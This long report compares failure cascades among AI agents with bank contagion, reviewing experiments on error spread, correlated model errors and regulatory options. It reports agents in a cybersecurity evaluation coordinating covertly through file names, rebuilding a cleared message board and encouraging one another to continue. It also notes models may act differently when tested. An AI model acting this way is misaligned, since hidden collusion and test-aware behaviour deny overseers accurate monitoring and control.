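Cascades among AI agents partly resemble financial contagion. A popular base model is like an asset that every bank holds, a provider is like a hub in a banking network, and a rush on a shared resource is like a bank run. Agents that trade or borrow for their owners can owe real money, so models of bank contagion apply to them without changes.

Most AI agents do not owe one another money, so an agent that stops working or gives a wrong answer leaves no unpaid loan behind. Agents also have no capital. A bank can absorb losses until its capital runs out, whereas an agent either accepts a false message or does not. The closest equivalent to capital is checking for errors, but a check does not run down with use. It can catch a thousand errors and still catch the next, or it can miss the same error every time.

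The largest difference from bank networks is that agents can pass on an error without dividing it. In the complete four-bank network, the other three banks shared the loss from Bank A's failure. If an agent sends a false figure to three others, each of them gets the whole error, so the dense network loses its main advantage. Agents can copy corrections just as easily, which has no equivalent among banks. Much of the harm also falls on people outside the network, such as the retailer's customers, so the number of agents affected is a poor measure of the damage.

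Researchers have therefore borrowed from the study of epidemics more than from Eisenberg and Noe's payment equation. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, model a false claim in a network where every agent has k links. In its simplest form, their condition depends on

R = q × τ × k

Here q is the chance that an agent exposed to the claim adopts it and passes it on, and τ is how strongly a misled agent exposes each neighbour before being corrected. The claim tends to die out if R is below 1 and can multiply if R is above 1.

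More links raise R, but they also let agents compare answers. In an illustration with 32 agents, each right 65 percent of the time, an agent must hear from 16 others before a majority vote is right 90 percent of the time. With τ at 0.12 and q at one third, errors die out if agents have fewer than 25 links, so 16 to 24 links give that accuracy without letting errors spread. With q at two thirds, errors die out only if agents have at most 12 links, which is too few for 90 percent accuracy. The calculation assumes that agents make independent mistakes, which the evidence on language models contradicts.

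The result also depends on τ staying the same as links are added. If each agent has a fixed amount of influence to divide among its recipients, the number of links drops out of the formula. Influence then behaves a little like a bank's loss, where each creditor's share shrinks as the number of creditors grows.

### How one false claim spreads

Niu and colleagues varied the links among six copies of the model grok-4.3 and planted a false claim with one copy. On average, one third of that copy's neighbours adopted the claim in every layout, so the number of agents misled directly rose from 0.67 in a ring, with two neighbours each, to 1.33 with four neighbours and 1.67 in a complete network, with five. On 12 of the 36 tasks, the researchers let the claim keep spreading, and it reached 20 percent of the other agents in the ring and 33 percent in both denser layouts.

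Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found much wider spread in *From Spark to Fire*. They tested six popular software frameworks for organising agents into teams, putting a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into one agent's instructions. In five of the six, every agent came to rely on the notice, including in teams with a reviewer. An instruction carries more authority than a message from another agent, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies.

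How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In two frameworks where a manager agent directs the workers, an error planted with the manager reached every agent. An error planted with a worker reached 9.7 percent of agents in one framework and 15.9 percent in the other. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in a network that the agents formed themselves. False claims from central agents spread faster and further, while the group often contained those from agents at the edge. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) ran six agents through 1,317 questions in several layouts, and false claims multiplied most in the layout with a few well-connected agents.

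An older experiment seems to conflict with these findings. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent faulty and found that performance fell by 5.5 percent in hierarchical teams, 10.5 percent in flat ones and 23.7 percent in chains. But in the hierarchical teams the faulty agent was always a subordinate, so the experiment did not test errors by the agent at the top. That agent could compare several answers and filter out errors from below, which is consistent with the low figures for workers in Xie and colleagues' test. The damage was far greater in writing code than in translation, and deliberate errors sometimes improved results, by up to 12 percent in one system where agents debate.

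Adding links among agents can therefore help or hurt, as it can among banks. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) found that sparse layouts resisted errors better, while dense ones spread useful insights better. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), agents that worked without contact corrected none of one another's errors, while debate between peers cut errors by 22.7 percent on average.

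### Different models, the same mistakes

Using models from several companies may not fully protect a firm from the common-model problem, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers in two public sets of test results. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time in one set, which covered 71 models, and 42 percent of the time in the other, which covered 349. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33 and 13 percent.

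Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes tend to coincide. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a newer and narrower test, found a similar pattern. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions.

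Part of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since some wrong answers look plausible to anyone. If so, the errors would still be correlated, and switching suppliers would be less likely to avoid them.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest, and all firms used the same job description. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 percent got none, though some of them may have been a poor fit. When firms competed to fill their jobs, they hired the best people by using the newest models, which were similar but accurate enough to make up for it. Using more varied models can therefore lead to worse hires if the alternatives are less accurate.

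Identical agents can also act alike without any of them being wrong. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an experiment in which 30 agents started a software project together and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents that had no way to coordinate shared a job queue with limited capacity. Each tried to get its jobs through by checking the queue up to 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

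Giving each agent a different number can help agents running the same model spread out their requests. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. Groups running the model Sol completed 6 jobs on average, compared with 7.25 when each agent also received a different private number and 5.12 when all nine received the same number. The agents made almost the same total number of requests for the most popular option whether their numbers were different or identical, but those requests were spread more evenly across groups when the numbers were different. Different numbers had no effect on groups running another model, Haiku, whose agents chose the same option every time.

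### Safe agents in unsafe teams

A group can also fail without any error spreading. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching the required 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The models therefore had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within the cost limit.

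In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coders. With some models, the team's programs caught far fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and about 35 for two others, but only 1 and 5 points for the remaining two. On a second task, a news recommender that had to trade page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's gap on one task was therefore a poor guide to its gap on the other.

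Srinivasan and colleagues favour diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to somebody else, as the explanation. Agents in teams less often ran the whole program on real data, so they discovered fewer harms, and they fixed a smaller share of those they discovered. In the sepsis task, a single agent scored 24 points above a team on average across models, but only 4 points above among runs that matched on testing, discovering and fixing. This is a statistical association based on another model's reading of the agents' records, and it was much weaker in the recommender task. Reviews by other agents and a group chat did not reliably help. Putting one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, and having the manager write down the safety requirements first, usually helped.

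In that study, all the agents worked for the same client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each user a separate agent and made the agents share a scarce resource. Across 77 scenarios, it compared these teams with a single coordinator that served all the users. The table shows how close each came to the best possible result. For the clinic, it shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

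| Shared resource | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Full clinic calendar, facts given in one call | 83% | 71% | 89% | 85% |
| Full clinic calendar, facts scattered over several calls | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

In all these cases the agents on a team could message one another. In the computing task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen, though the larger teams also faced different scenarios. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents succeeded 81 percent of the time when they could not message one another and relied on shared patient notes, compared with 70 percent when they could message.

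In a fourth setting, agents placing group orders or bookings often acted before reading their messages. One user's special request reached the ordering agent in at least 94 percent of cases, but the agent had read it before ordering in only 47 to 67 percent. Similarly, a solvent firm can fail because cash arrives a day late. When the researchers reran failed cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73 percent of the Opus 5 runs kept the request, compared with 46 percent of reruns without the block.

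The fixes that worked varied by setting. A lead agent helped with the computing budget, but giving a lead sole control of checkout did not improve the group orders. With better instructions, the clinic teams outperformed the coordinator, so teams of agents do not inevitably do worse. The coordinator also saw everyone's requests, an advantage that real users may not be able to arrange.

### Faults in deployed systems

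On 23 July 2026, according to OpenAI (2026), a failure during network maintenance at an infrastructure provider cut traffic to and from one region. Users of ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the service that gives other companies access to OpenAI's models saw errors. Service began to recover after three and a half hours, but then the provider's automatic protection against malicious traffic caused a second wave of disruption that lasted another three hours. Like the rising margin calls of March 2020, this safeguard prolonged the disruption.

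OpenAI reported that two days later an incompatible configuration update disrupted its login system, and the same three products had errors for about 85 minutes over two periods. Anthropic had similar incidents that February, when errors on a single model, Opus 4.6, affected its chatbot, its coding agent and its service for other companies. The errors lasted about three hours on 16 February and about 20 minutes on 25 February, when they also affected its service for government. Faults in outside tools can also disrupt AI products. On 20 July an outage at GitHub, the website where programmers store code, disrupted Codex for three hours, according to Pingoru (2026), which tracks status pages.

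A decline in quality can be harder to notice than an outage. Three unrelated changes to Anthropic's coding agent in March and April 2026 made its work worse without stopping it, and users complained for six weeks. Each change affected a different group of users on its own schedule, so people reported very different symptoms, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). An agent that relied on the provider would have kept receiving answers throughout.

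In all these incidents the fault reached users directly from the hub, and none of the reports describes a failure that then passed from one customer's agent to another's. The best-known case of spread between agents came from a 2026 cybersecurity evaluation, during which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes how the agents left messages for one another in file names and used methods that others had posted. One agent gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue. OpenAI cleared this message board without noticing it was there, and the agents later set it up again.

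It is hard to tell how much the agents influenced one another. Anderson points out that an agent would probably find the board only if it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents that joined may have been the ones most inclined to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off some monitoring for the test and used models less likely to refuse.

### Why none of this gives an estimate of losses

A few qualitative results are fairly stable. In every experiment that compared the two, errors spread further from agents at the center of a network than from agents at its edge. Different models make many of the same mistakes, and agents that behave well alone can do badly in a group. This last result has exceptions, and the size of the effect varies greatly.

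One could estimate the expected loss by adapting the way banks estimate losses on loans. Nagaraj (2026), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, does this in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* by multiplying the probability that an agent does something harmful, the severity of the harm, and its "blast radius", which replaces the bank's exposure to the borrower. The experiments provide very little of the data this formula needs.

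These studies don't show how likely a cascade is, because in most of them the researchers planted the error themselves, much as the bank simulations start from an assumed failure. They rarely show how severe a cascade would be, because they measure test scores or the share of agents that repeat a claim. Provider reports don't supply this information either. While the July outage was under way, OpenAI's status page listed 18 affected components, but the company had not disclosed how many requests failed or how many customers were affected, according to BTW Media. Even those figures would not show what customers lost, since many could wait and try again.

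Researchers have studied how far a failure spreads more than any other aspect of cascades. Xie and colleagues fitted an epidemic model that closely matched their observed curves, although those curves came from the same runs used to fit the model. The estimated chance that one misled agent misleads another in a given round was 37 percent when all agents talked to one another and 92 percent when they were arranged in a chain. This is the clearest example of why such estimates don't transfer, since a figure from one layout would badly mispredict the other.

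A small change in the probability that an agent believes an error can greatly change how far the error spreads. If each misled agent contacts three new agents, and each of those has a 30 percent chance of believing the error, then each misled agent misleads 0.9 others on average. An error that starts with one agent then misleads an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10, in total. At 33 percent the average is 100. At 34 percent it is limited only by the number of agents. Nobody can measure that probability to within a few percentage points for a real population of agents, which includes many models, prompts and levels of checking.

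There is also no map of which agents depend on which. The Mexican bank simulations had complete records of exposures, but their results still depended on how the researchers assumed banks would respond. Agents change faster than banks do, too. Huang and colleagues ran their tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which companies have since replaced several times. In the sepsis task, the gap between a single agent and a team ranged from 1 to 59 points among models that one company released within about a year.

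## Whether similar structural rules could govern AI agents

Bank regulators could set rules without estimating the losses from a cascade because each rule relied on something a supervisor could count. A similar rule for AI agents would need a way to count dependencies, an authority able to enforce the rule, and a substitute for capital. European and British authorities have begun counting dependencies.

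### Lists of critical suppliers

Three regimes single out technology companies or AI models without estimating what their failure would cost.

| | DORA (EU, finance) | Critical third parties (UK, finance) | AI Act (EU, all sectors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Systemic importance, use for critical functions, difficulty of replacement | Whether failure could threaten financial stability or confidence | More than 10²⁵ operations in training, or a decision on other criteria |
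| Who decides | Three European supervisory authorities | The Treasury, after consulting regulators and the supplier | The European Commission |
| What follows | Inspections and recommendations | Binding rules and investigations | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| Position in early December 2026 | 19 suppliers, no specialist AI developer | 9 suppliers, no specialist AI developer | Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 |

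Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, each EU financial firm keeps a register of its technology contracts. The EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities combined the registers, assessed the suppliers and heard objections from those they planned to designate as critical, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Their November 2025 list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Officials at a Paris conference on 2 December 2026 said specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

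Parliament created the UK's critical third parties regime in 2023, but MLex's *UK 'critical third parties' regime to mark one year* reported that no firm had been designated by the end of its first year in operation. The Treasury designated four cloud companies in July 2026 and five other suppliers, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, on 17 November. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the government expects the list to stay short.

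Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 500 trillion operations a second, would reach that total in about 23 days. The developer must notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. Training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, but a poor guide to who relies on it. A huge model with no customers would exceed the threshold, while a small model that processes invoices at half of Europe's banks would not. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its reach. The Act presumes that reach is high once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Of the measures in the three regimes, this user count comes closest to measuring dependence across the whole economy.

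None of the three is a limit, so a bank may still run all its agents on one designated supplier, although DORA requires it to assess that concentration first. British regulators can set and enforce rules for the suppliers on their list, according to HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024), while DORA's overseers mainly inspect and recommend. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported doubts about how much control DORA would give European regulators over American cloud companies.

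The regimes produce data on failures caused by suppliers. Suppliers caused a third of technology failures in DORA's first annual report (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). The European Central Bank traced about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks to suppliers (EconoTimes, 2026, *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks*). Neither figure shows how many firms a single fault hit at once, which is what a limit on shared dependence is meant to reduce.

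### Who knows enough to be responsible

Under both financial regimes, each bank remains responsible for the risks its suppliers bring. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that this makes sense only if the bank can foresee and control those risks. They examined British rules on online platforms and financial services, data protection law and the AI Act, and found that agents weaken both assumptions. The user sets an agent's goal, but the agent chooses the means, may recruit other agents, and can make payments before anyone has checked them.

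Knowledge is also scattered among the companies involved. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it. The software firm that adapts the model for banks is often smaller and less expert. The bank knows its own business but may never hear about the weaknesses. Some faults appear only when the companies' parts of the system run together, so no company could have found them alone.

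Suppose a bank's agent pays a forged invoice because an update made the model rely too much on text in attachments, and the software firm had removed a confirmation step. Under current rules, the bank answers to its regulator for the whole failure. Reed and colleagues would keep the bank mainly responsible but also hold the model developer and the software firm to account, according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Microsoft, which is on both the EU and British lists, funded the research, though the proposal would add to the duties of companies like it.

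Dividing blame this way requires reconstructing what happened, and a model's account of its own decisions may be unrelated to their real cause. Reed and colleagues also conclude that supervision after the event becomes ineffective when agents act on their own. Both are reasons to prefer rules that apply in advance and bind the supplier directly.

### Isolation does not stop a shared fault

Nagaraj and the Federal Reserve Board's Seung Jung Lee reach a similar conclusion using mathematics. In a preliminary version of their monograph, dated August 2026, they distinguish between a compromise that spreads from agent to agent and a fault in a model that all the agents share.

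For the compromise, suppose each agent can reach c others at random and the compromise passes along each link with probability q. As in Niu and colleagues' model of false claims, an outbreak can take off only if the product β = c × q is above 1. It can then reach a share S of all agents, where

S = 1 − e^(−βS)

If each agent can reach 10 others and the chance of transmission is 15 percent, each compromised agent infects 1.5 others on average at the start (β = 1.5), and the outbreak reaches 58 percent of all agents (S). Splitting the agents into ten groups with no links between them cuts the share reached from one starting point to 5.8 percent. Using different models, so that an attack that works on one agent rarely works on another, might lower the chance of transmission to 8 percent. Then β is 0.8 and the outbreak dies out.

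A faulty update to a shared model reaches all ten groups at once, so separating the groups does not limit the damage. Suppose such a fault has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and costs $100 per agent, while ordinary, unrelated faults cost an average of $1 per agent each year. The expected annual loss is $2 per agent. In the worst 5 percent of years, the average loss is $21 per agent, because one in five of those years contains the shared fault. This worst-year average is the same for a thousand agents or a million. Without the shared fault, it would fall toward $1 as the number of agents grew.

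Isolation also fails against an attacker who breaks into every group separately, and against agents that persuade one another. In an example from the monograph, β is 0.8 for technical links, which would be safe on its own, but messages between agents add 0.4. The total of 1.2 is enough for an outbreak to reach 31 percent of the agents, assuming that a persuaded agent spreads the technical compromise as well as the message. If it spreads only the message, the same values are safe.

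Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should limit shared dependence on any one foundation model before problems occur. Their numbers are illustrative, and part of the conclusion rests on the assumption that reviewers cannot stop an irreversible action before it takes effect. They acknowledge that the result weakens if reviewers can sometimes stop such actions.

### A concentration limit

A concentration limit would cap the share of a critical function that depends on one model or provider. A bank might have to keep each provider's share of the agent work behind its payments below half. The supervisor would count the tasks that would stop if that provider stopped, including tasks that reach it through other software firms. A bank that buys fraud checks from one vendor and customer service from another may be relying on the same model for both, as two borrowers may depend on one source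 of funding. If a vendor won't disclose its model, the bank could count all such work under a single "unknown provider", as it does with opaque funds under the Basel standard.

Financial supervisors could use the DORA registers to enforce such a limit on banks. Hospitals, electricity companies and retailers have other regulators or none, and nobody adds up how much all of them depend on one model.

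Under similar rules for AI agents, spare capacity would play the role that capital plays for banks. A firm whose provider fails can move the work if it has a tested alternative, whereas a bank cannot replace a loan that has defaulted. The European Central Bank recommended in November 2026 that financial firms map their dependence on AI and cloud companies and plan fallbacks across several providers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*.

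Whether splitting work evenly between providers is safer depends on the size of the shock, as it does among banks. Suppose ten banks use two providers, A and B. If five banks rely wholly on A and five wholly on B, A's failure stops five banks. If every bank divides its work equally, A's failure halves the capacity of all ten. The even split is safer if a bank can keep payments moving at half capacity, but if each bank needs 60 percent, all ten stop.

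A related problem is the number of models in use. The table extends the earlier example to several models, each used by an equal share of the agents. It assumes that each model has an independent 1 percent chance of a serious fault.

| Models | Loss per agent, averaged over all agents, when one model fails | Chance that at least one fails in a year | Average loss per agent in the worst 5% of years |
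|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 1% | $21 |
| 2 | $50 | 2% | $21 |
| 5 | $20 | 4.9% | $21 |
| 10 | $10 | 9.6% | $12 |

Using five models instead of one makes serious faults smaller but more frequent, with no gain by this measure. The limit is worth having if a fault that hits all agents does more than five times the harm of one that hits a fifth of them. That is plausible, because other providers and human staff can cover for a fifth of the agents but not for all of them. If harm rises with the square of the share affected, using five models cuts the expected harm to about a fifth of its level with one. The Federal Reserve faced the same question when it had to decide whether the damage from a bank's failure rises faster than the bank's score. Nobody has measured how quickly harm rises with the share of agents affected. Kim and colleagues' results on correlated errors also suggest that models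 from different companies may share faults, which would make the gain smaller than the table suggests.

Diversity would also not stop agents from copying one another under pressure. In another part of the monograph, each agent's losses include a fraction of the other agents' average loss. If that fraction rises from 0.2 in calm periods to 0.8 in a crisis, average losses quadruple, even if no two agents share a model. Nobody has tested whether agents defer to each other more in a crisis. They may copy each other little to begin with. In an experiment that Nagaraj and Lee cite, agents followed their own information 61 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 percent for finance professionals. Explicitly telling the agents to maximise profit made them join more cascades.

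Firms could meet a limit without becoming safer. They might sign a second contract and never use it, choose a fallback built on the same underlying model, or reclassify a function as non-critical. Software can switch between providers from one request to the next, so a firm could also comply only on the reporting date, as some banks shrink their balance sheets at the end of the year.

The limit could backfire when it is most needed. If provider A handles 60 percent of requests and provider B handles 40 percent with capacity for 50, A's failure sends 60 percent to a provider that can take only 10 more. B then slows down or fails for its own customers too. A rule on fallbacks therefore needs a matching rule on providers' spare capacity, which is expensive to maintain. A second model may also be worse at the job, and learning to check two models costs a small firm proportionally more than a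 large one.

### A clearing hub for agents' transactions

Some rules could apply to transactions instead of suppliers. Under a clearing mandate for agents, orders and payments above a certain size would have to pass through an intermediary that checks who the agent acts for, records the transaction, collects a deposit and can halt trading. The regulator would count the transactions and check whether they went through the intermediary, as it does with swaps.

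Suppose a faulty agent places 500 orders of $400 in ten minutes, worth $200,000. The hub requires a deposit of 10 percent of open orders, and the agent's owner has posted $1,000. The hub accepts the first 25 orders and holds the other 475. If the owner refuses to pay for the 25, the sellers have at least the deposit. If the owner ran 50 agents that each bought from a different seller, the hub would also see the total of their orders, but no single seller would. Credit Suisse and the other banks that dealt with Archegos could not see its total positions across banks.

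Most of the economic case for clearing does not apply to AI agents, because it depends on netting, and one agent's mistake does not cancel another's. A hub could still set limits, keep records and halt activity.

The deposit is the closest thing to capital in any of the three proposals, but it covers only financial losses. Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents have no general equivalent of capital, because capital works when the loss and the buffer are in the same unit and a later payment can make up for the loss. A deposit can repay a seller, but it can't restore a deleted database or make a leaked medical record private again.

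A hub that holds a payment until its checks are finished can prevent the harm, so the monograph's pessimistic conclusion about monitoring does not apply to it. A hub that only keeps records for later investigation would help regulators learn, but it would not stop an irreversible action.

Payment supervisors could enforce the rule where agents spend money through banks and card companies, which already screen transactions. Owners might respond by splitting orders to stay below the threshold, opening accounts under several names, or paying in something other than money, such as computing credits. Agents can also influence each other without any transaction, as OpenAI's agents did through file names during the attack on Hugging Face. For such cases, Nagaraj and Lee suggest that agents should be able to tell their owner's instructions from text from another agent, that a request from another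 agent should never carry the owner's permissions, and that designers should limit which agents may contact which.

The strongest objection is that the hub would itself be a shared dependency. A hub that works 99.9 percent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and every agent that must use it stops at once. An error in its checks affects every user. It is also a valuable target, since a single breach would give an attacker access to everything behind it. Several competing hubs would reduce that danger, but each would have a record of only part of an owner's commitments, just as splitting trades among clearing houses reduces netting.

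The power to halt activity carries risks, because a hub's managers could rely on a safeguard that prolongs a failure or switch off one that might have limited it. An automatic safeguard prolonged OpenAI's outage of July 2026, and staff at the London Metal Exchange switched off price bands that might have slowed the nickel market.

### A surcharge on the most depended-upon providers

A surcharge would require extra testing, insurance or reserves from the providers whose failure would do the most harm. A regulator could score each provider on how many firms use it for critical functions, the value of that work and the difficulty of replacing it, which would quantify DORA's criteria. The AI Act already does something somewhat similar by requiring extra testing of models trained with large amounts of compute.

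There is a theoretical case for such rules. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that connected firms, left to themselves, spend too little on prevention, and that the shortfall grows with how far a firm's failure would spread. The Basel Committee used similar reasoning for G-SIBs.

Converting a score into an amount is harder. The Federal Reserve used 28 years of data on bank losses, but there is no similar record linking the testing of AI agents to their failures. A standard statistical rule can serve as a rough substitute. To be 95 percent confident that serious faults occur in fewer than one task in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trial tasks without a fault. For one in 20,000, the tester needs about 60,000. A provider that supports twice as much critical work as another needs half the fault rate to keep expected damage the same, so it needs twice as many trials.

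But trials measure only the situations they cover, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Each update also changes the system, so the provider would have to repeat the trials or show that the old results still apply. The count does not give the true fault rate, but it is a defensible basis for requiring more of the most important providers.

Financial reserves and insurance are weaker tools here than in banking. Reserves could compensate customers after an outage, but unlike a bank's capital they would not keep the service running. Insurance would not either, and it would be hard to price. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about $10 million of claims a year and will rarely pay more than $20 million. If all 1,000 firms rely on one model and the losses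 come from a fault in that model, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion about once in a century. To set its premiums and reserves, it would need an estimate of how likely such a fault is, which nobody has.

Enforcement would be split among bodies that each oversee only some of the companies involved. The European Commission oversees developers under the AI Act, financial authorities oversee suppliers under DORA, and a developer can be subject to one law but not the other. The EU and British financial authorities signed an agreement in January 2026 to cooperate on critical suppliers, which at least covers companies active in both markets.

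A developer could avoid a compute threshold by staying just under it or by training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. Measures of dependence are harder to manipulate because customers also report them. A provider could still divide its customers among subsidiaries, so regulators would have to count the subsidiaries together.

Designation might also attract customers. Business Quarter reports that AI companies have expressed interest in joining DORA's regime, and according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third-party providers*, suppliers may apply voluntarily. Some may prefer answering to one supervisor over answering questions from hundreds of banks. But if buyers treat designation as an endorsement, or expect the government to keep a designated company running, the regime could increase the concentration it is meant to control.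 Researchers cited in CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* argue that the EU's dependence on Big Tech's infrastructure and expertise could give those companies more influence over how regulators apply its AI rules.

The burden on new rivals depends on which score the rule uses. If the surcharge rises with dependence on a provider, the market leader pays the most and new rivals pay little. Under a compute threshold, a newcomer with a large model and few customers has the same duties as the leader.

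### Acting before anyone can calibrate the rules

Supporters of early rules can point out that regulators do not need a forecast to rank some of the options. In the monograph's model, separating agents into groups cannot reduce a fault that all of them share, however likely the fault is, so a rule aimed at shared faults has to make them less widely shared or less likely. In experiments, errors also consistently spread further from central agents, which supports stricter rules for those agents.

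Regulators who wait for a calibrated model might also have to wait for the disasters that would supply its data. The Basel Committee set its 25 percent limit without such a model, and supervisors began to collect data on links between banks only after a crisis had shown they needed it. Even without a cap, registers of AI suppliers would give researchers data on links that they now lack.

AI failures are also easier to rehearse than bank failures. A regulator cannot make a large bank default for practice, but a supervisor could ask firms to stop using an AI provider for an hour on a quiet Sunday and see how many kept their payments moving, how long the switch took and whether the fallback provider handled the extra load. Repeated drills would show how firms adapt, which researchers had to assume in most models of bank contagion.

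Opponents can reply that bank supervisors had audited balance sheets, a legal definition of a counterparty, an agreed measure of capital and staff who knew the banks, all of which took generations to develop. An agent can start twenty copies of itself and close them a minute later, so counting agents is of little use. Owners and providers are legal persons and easier to count, which is a reason to aim the rules at them, but their reports can go out of date quickly. A firm can replace the model behind an agent by changing one line in its settings, whereas Britain took about three years to go from its law to its first four designations.

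The rankings are also less settled than supporters suggest. In most bank models, smaller debts between banks are safer if capital stays the same. No result for agents is as solid, because extra links let agents correct errors as well as spread them, and an extra model brings its own faults. A regulator who sets a cap now may be choosing between common small failures and rare large ones without knowing which does more harm. Provisional rules also tend to last. The 25 percent limit has been in place since 1991, and the Basel Committee's standard still contains the exemption for clearing houses that the committee promised to review by 2016.

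These objections are strongest against the hub, which would create a new point of failure before anyone knew whether it was worth the risk. They are weakest against registers and drills, which are easy to reverse and would produce the missing data. A cap falls between these, and the case for it would be stronger if drills showed that harm rises faster than the share of firms affected. Supervisors already have some of the necessary contacts. *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that regulators are asking banks about their AI agents and their plans for recovering from cyberattacks, and a drill would show whether those plans work.
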